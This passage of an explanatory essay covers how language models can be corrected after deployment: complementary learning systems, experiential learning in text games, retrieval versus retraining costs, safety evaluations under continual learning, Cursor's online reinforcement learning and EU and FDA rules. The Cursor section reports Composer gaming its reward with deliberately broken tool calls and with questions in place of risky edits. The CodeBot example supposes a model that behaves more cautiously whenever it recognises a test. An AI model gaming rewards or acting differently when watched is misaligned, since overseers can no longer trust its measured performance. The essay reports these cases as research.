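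Waiting also gives the developer better training data. If the Lindholm changes its closing day again before the next round, the developer can replace the note and avoid training the model on the outdated day. They also have time to settle contradictions between notes, write varied examples and mix in older corrections. Until the next round, the correction works only when the search finds the note and the model follows it.

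### Fast and slow learning in the brain

This design resembles an influential theory of human memory. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then reactivates them in the neocortex. Each reactivation changes the neocortex a little, and because new memories alternate with old ones, the neocortex can absorb the new memories without losing the old ones.

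Some of the evidence comes from two studies of brain damage, in which rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience showed no sign of remembering it, while rats that lost the hippocampus later remembered it much better. If memories had simply faded with time, the older ones should have been weaker.

McClelland and colleagues also showed why a network might need to learn slowly. They took a small network that had learned about eight plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly, but it began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. Its answers about other birds worsened most. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, learning took much longer but did very little damage.

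*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updates complementary learning systems theory. It argues that the brain can replay important memories more often than their frequency in life would suggest. A developer could likewise train a model on corrections about drug doses more often than on those about museum hours. The paper also reports that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. A correction often contradicts something the model has learned, so the model may need to learn it more slowly.

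The division of labour in the brain is probably less sharp than the original theory proposed. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites findings that people can learn general patterns within minutes, possibly with the help of the hippocampus. The case for two-speed correction rests on how artificial networks forget, so these findings don't weaken it.

### Online Experiential Learning

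Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tested a two-speed system at Microsoft. Their models played two text games without knowing the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player has to cross a grid of nine squares without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. After each move, the game describes what happened. Each round of learning has four steps:

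1. The current model plays, and a program records the games.
2. The model reads the recorded games one by one, along with its notes so far, and adds general lessons about the rules or good strategy. It repeats the whole process ten times to produce ten sets of notes.
3. The program takes a second batch of games and cuts each one off before a move. The student model writes the next move without any notes. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees one set of notes as well, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
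4. The trained model replaces the old one and plays new games.

For each token the student writes, the third step reduces

KL(student(· | game so far) ‖ teacher(· | notes, game so far)).

This is close to the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used, but with notes instead of a worked example. Nobody has to score the moves, and the training computer doesn't need access to the game.

The table shows how often the models won. A dash means that there was nothing to train on.

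| Model and game | Experience supplied | Experience in the context | After training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | None | 7.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Raw records of games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | None | 7.3% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

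Training on the lessons drawn from conversations worked better than keeping those lessons in the context. Training on the raw conversation logs produced almost no improvement.

The smaller model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were too hard for the smaller one to carry out. But in O'Neill and colleagues' study of facts, examples written by a stronger model worked best, perhaps because stating a fact takes less skill than following a strategy.

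Adding more notes stopped helping after a while, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the context filling up. Training on the notes and starting a new round raised the win rate again. The smallest model also needed less reasoning as it improved, and by the third round its answers in Frozen Lake were about 70% of their original length.

Over two rounds, that model stayed about as good at following general instructions as it was at the start, while a model trained on answers the teacher had written in advance became clearly worse. But each round had only 20 training steps, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen after fifty rounds.

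Correcting facts would be harder than learning these games, because a museum guide may need thousands of separate corrections rather than a few general lessons that apply to every Sokoban board. A visitor's complaint may also be mistaken, whereas the games give accurate feedback. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which covers the method used in the third step, also applied it to lessons from mathematics problems without using the right answers.

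### Does a fixed model have to make errors?

Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (AAAI-26) that any fixed model must hallucinate on some questions. They describe two ways to escape this limit, retrieval and continual learning.

One proof lists all possible models and pairs each with a different question. It then defines the right answer to each question as anything except the paired model's most likely answer, so every model gets at least one question wrong. But these answers are defined only to make the models fail, and they have no connection to facts like closing days or drug doses. The proof also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever that is the model's most likely answer. Abstaining isn't stating a falsehood, so the proof doesn't show that models have to hallucinate in the usual sense.

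Another proof uses the fact that no computer program can predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Here too, a model could decline to answer.

The argument that matters most for factual correction is that a model of limited size can't reproduce more information than it can store. It will therefore fail if someone asks for enough exact detail, such as the wording of a particular paragraph in a novel.

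For retrieval, Wang and colleagues imagine an oracle whose answers are right by definition, so a system that copies them never makes a mistake. Real retrieval doesn't guarantee correct answers.

They describe continual learning as a series of updates, each of which adds some new information, d, and argue that each update raises the model's capacity:

K(h(t+1)) ≈ K(h(t)) + K(d | h(t)).

K(h) is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the model h, and K(d | h) measures the information in d that the model doesn't already contain.

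A model of fixed size can't keep adding information indefinitely. Seven billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, however often a developer trains them. An update can use spare capacity, but once none is left, the model can store new information only by losing some of what it already holds.

The two-number memory from the section on fact editing reaches this limit with a third fact. Its weights, (1, −0.75), correctly give 1 for the Lindholm and 0 for the gallery. A third museum with the key (0, 1) gets −0.75, when the output should be 0 or 1. Any change to the weights that corrects this makes at least one of the other two outputs wrong. The developer has to add a weight or store the third fact elsewhere.

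There is a simpler reason to keep correcting a model, and it needs no theorem: facts change after training ends.

### When training costs less than looking things up

Wang and colleagues also compare the costs of the two escapes. If users ask about one fact N times, retrieval costs

N × (cost of answering + cost of lookup),

while a model trained on the fact costs

N × cost of answering + cost of update.

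The cost of answering is the same in both, so training is cheaper once

N > cost of update / cost of lookup.

Suppose a lookup costs $0.001 and training on one correction costs $0.50. Training then pays for itself after 500 questions about that fact, provided the fact doesn't change first.

The formula leaves out testing. If it costs $5,000 to test each new version, and each version contains m corrections, the break-even point becomes

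N > (0.50 + 5,000/m) / 0.001.

| Corrections in each release | Questions per fact before training pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000,500 |
| 100 | 50,500 |
| 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 |

Large batches are cheaper to test, but corrections have to wait longer, and every question about them needs a lookup in the meantime. A simple calculation balances the two costs. Suppose 100 corrections arrive each week and users ask about each of them 1,000 times a week, so that each waiting correction costs $1 a week in lookups. If the developer releases a new version every τ weeks, an average of 50τ corrections are waiting. The weekly cost is

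5,000/τ + 50τ,

which is lowest at τ = 10 weeks. Testing and lookups then cost $500 a week each. Weekly releases would cost $5,050 a week in total, about five times as much. If automation cut the cost of testing to $50, a release every week would be best. Testing would have to become a hundred times cheaper to justify releasing ten times as often.

These prices are invented, and other factors would change the best interval. When a search misses a note, users get wrong answers, which favours shorter intervals, but the training for each release can damage other answers, which favours longer ones. Updating the weights may also save nothing on lookups if the system can't tell which facts its weights hold reliably and so searches before every answer.

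### Retrieval, training or both

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of teaching Mistral-7B invented scientific facts, such as that an element called Aurorium is a superconductor at room temperature. One system looked up every answer, another relied on LoRA training alone, and a third started with lookups and trained the model on facts that users asked about often.

| System | Accuracy on the new facts | Forgetting on TriviaQA | Accuracy with 15% noise in the data |
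|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | about 98.6% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Continual training | about 81.0% | 12.4% | – |
| Both | about 96.5% | 1.1% | 92.3% |

With clean documents, these accuracies mean about 14 errors per 1,000 questions for retrieval, 35 for the combined system and 190 for training alone. The combined system was much more accurate than retrieval when the documents contained errors, and it used less computing time beyond a break-even point of about 287 questions. Computing time was measured per question, so it leaves out any retesting.

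The combined system may have forgotten less partly because it trained on fewer facts. Wang and colleagues don't separate this effect from that of combining the two methods.

To explain the resistance to noise, they looked at one frequently requested fact. After training on it, the model paid much less attention to the retrieved text, which they take as a sign that it relied on its own knowledge. Evidence from one fact is thin, but if they are right, a model that has learned to ignore a false document about the Lindholm may also ignore a correct note next year that the museum now closes on Wednesdays. The developer should test that case before relying on the combination.

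### When test results expire

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that test results stop being valid when the weights change during use. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot passes its safety tests and then learns from every conversation. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals often have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model in use, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

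According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that keep learning.

Constant testing might not solve the problem, because CodeBot could learn from the tests and start behaving more cautiously whenever it recognised one. A developer can reduce this risk by testing a separate copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data.

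A two-speed system avoids the worst of this because the developer trains a copy of the model while users keep the old version until the new one passes its tests. The Oxford essay accepts that test results stay valid between separate releases of this kind. The developer still has to decide how much to test each release. Several safeguards can make frequent releases less risky.

Regression tests repeat questions that earlier versions answered correctly. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups working on some form of continual learning and reports that some build these checks into every update. But comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. On a test of 1,000 questions, a loss of 0.2 percentage points is two answers, which could easily be chance, but fifty such losses add up to 10 points. The developer should also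 compare each version with the last one that passed the full set of tests, and repeat the full set when the difference exceeds a limit, which the Oxford essay calls a drift bound.

In a staged release, perhaps 1% of users get the new version first. This can reveal crashes and other faults that people notice, but users seldom report hallucinations, so someone also needs to check a sample of the new version's answers against reliable sources.

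If a fault appears after release, the developer can roll back to a saved version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Rolling back also removes every good correction trained into the weights since that version. If the developer had deleted the note about the Lindholm's closing day once the new weights contained that fact, the system would again send visitors to the museum on Tuesdays, when it is closed. Switching notes off after training is safer than deleting them, because the system can use them again after a rollback.

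Saved versions also help developers undo a single bad correction. The Oxford essay points out that developers can delete a harmful document from a store but have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But if they have logged what went into each update, they can return to a version saved before the bad correction and repeat the later training without it.

A store of notes used for retrieval or memory needs its own tests, although the essay treats these methods as a different matter because they leave the weights unchanged. A false note can mislead users as badly as a false fact in the weights, and a store that gains 100 notes a week is also a changing system. Testing it can take much less work than testing new weights if each note affects only a few questions.

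The Oxford essay expresses the hope that developers will eventually be able to check a model's internal mechanisms after each update, for example to see whether those behind its refusals are still intact. It acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, has updated models far more often than every ten weeks, the interval in the example above. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets zero for making no suggestion. A suggestion therefore earns points on average only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Kalai and colleagues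 proposed the same penalty rule for factual questions, on a different scale, but their rule rewards correct answers rather than the user's approval.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

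In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. The system collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests, and Cursor releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

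In a comparison with real users, the updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. These figures suggest that frequent updates can improve a product without immediately breaking it, but they don't measure factual accuracy or whether the model kept its older skills.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

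Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, since programmers often find out when it fails, but much less plausible for false facts, which users often fail to notice.

Cursor's main reason for updating so often also doesn't apply to most factual corrections. Reinforcement learning works best on the current model's own behaviour, and only users can show whether they want to keep its edits, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next step of training. A developer can usually check a factual answer without users, for example by looking up a museum's closing day in the museum's own notice. As in Dong and colleagues' method, the developer can have the current model write new answers throughout training and release only the final version.

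### Rules for models that keep learning

Regulators in the European Union and the United States have made rules for AI products that change after approval. These rules would not normally apply to an AI museum guide, but they could apply to a system that helps doctors diagnose patients.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A false answer could influence later inputs if it spread to websites that the model then used as sources. The text mentions "biased" outputs, so it is less clear how far the rule covers ordinary factual errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in the article's robustness provisions more generally.

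*Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, requires a new conformity assessment, an official check against the EU AI Act's requirements, after any substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it and documented it at the first assessment.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 43 itself isn't postponed, but an assessor has little to check until the requirements apply. The exception for planned changes remains in place.

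The same regulation may give some developers a reason not to update their models. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a routine weight update would count.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to do this for devices that use AI. A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without applying again for each one, though some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test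 them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

Such a plan would suit corrections that arrive in scheduled batches. A manufacturer could propose to retrain a device every three months on errors that doctors have confirmed, with a fixed set of tests and a minimum score for release. The manufacturer needs to know in advance what kind of change each update will make and how to check it, but not the individual errors. A plan to learn from whatever users say would be much harder to write, because the manufacturer couldn't specify what the updated device should do or how to test it.
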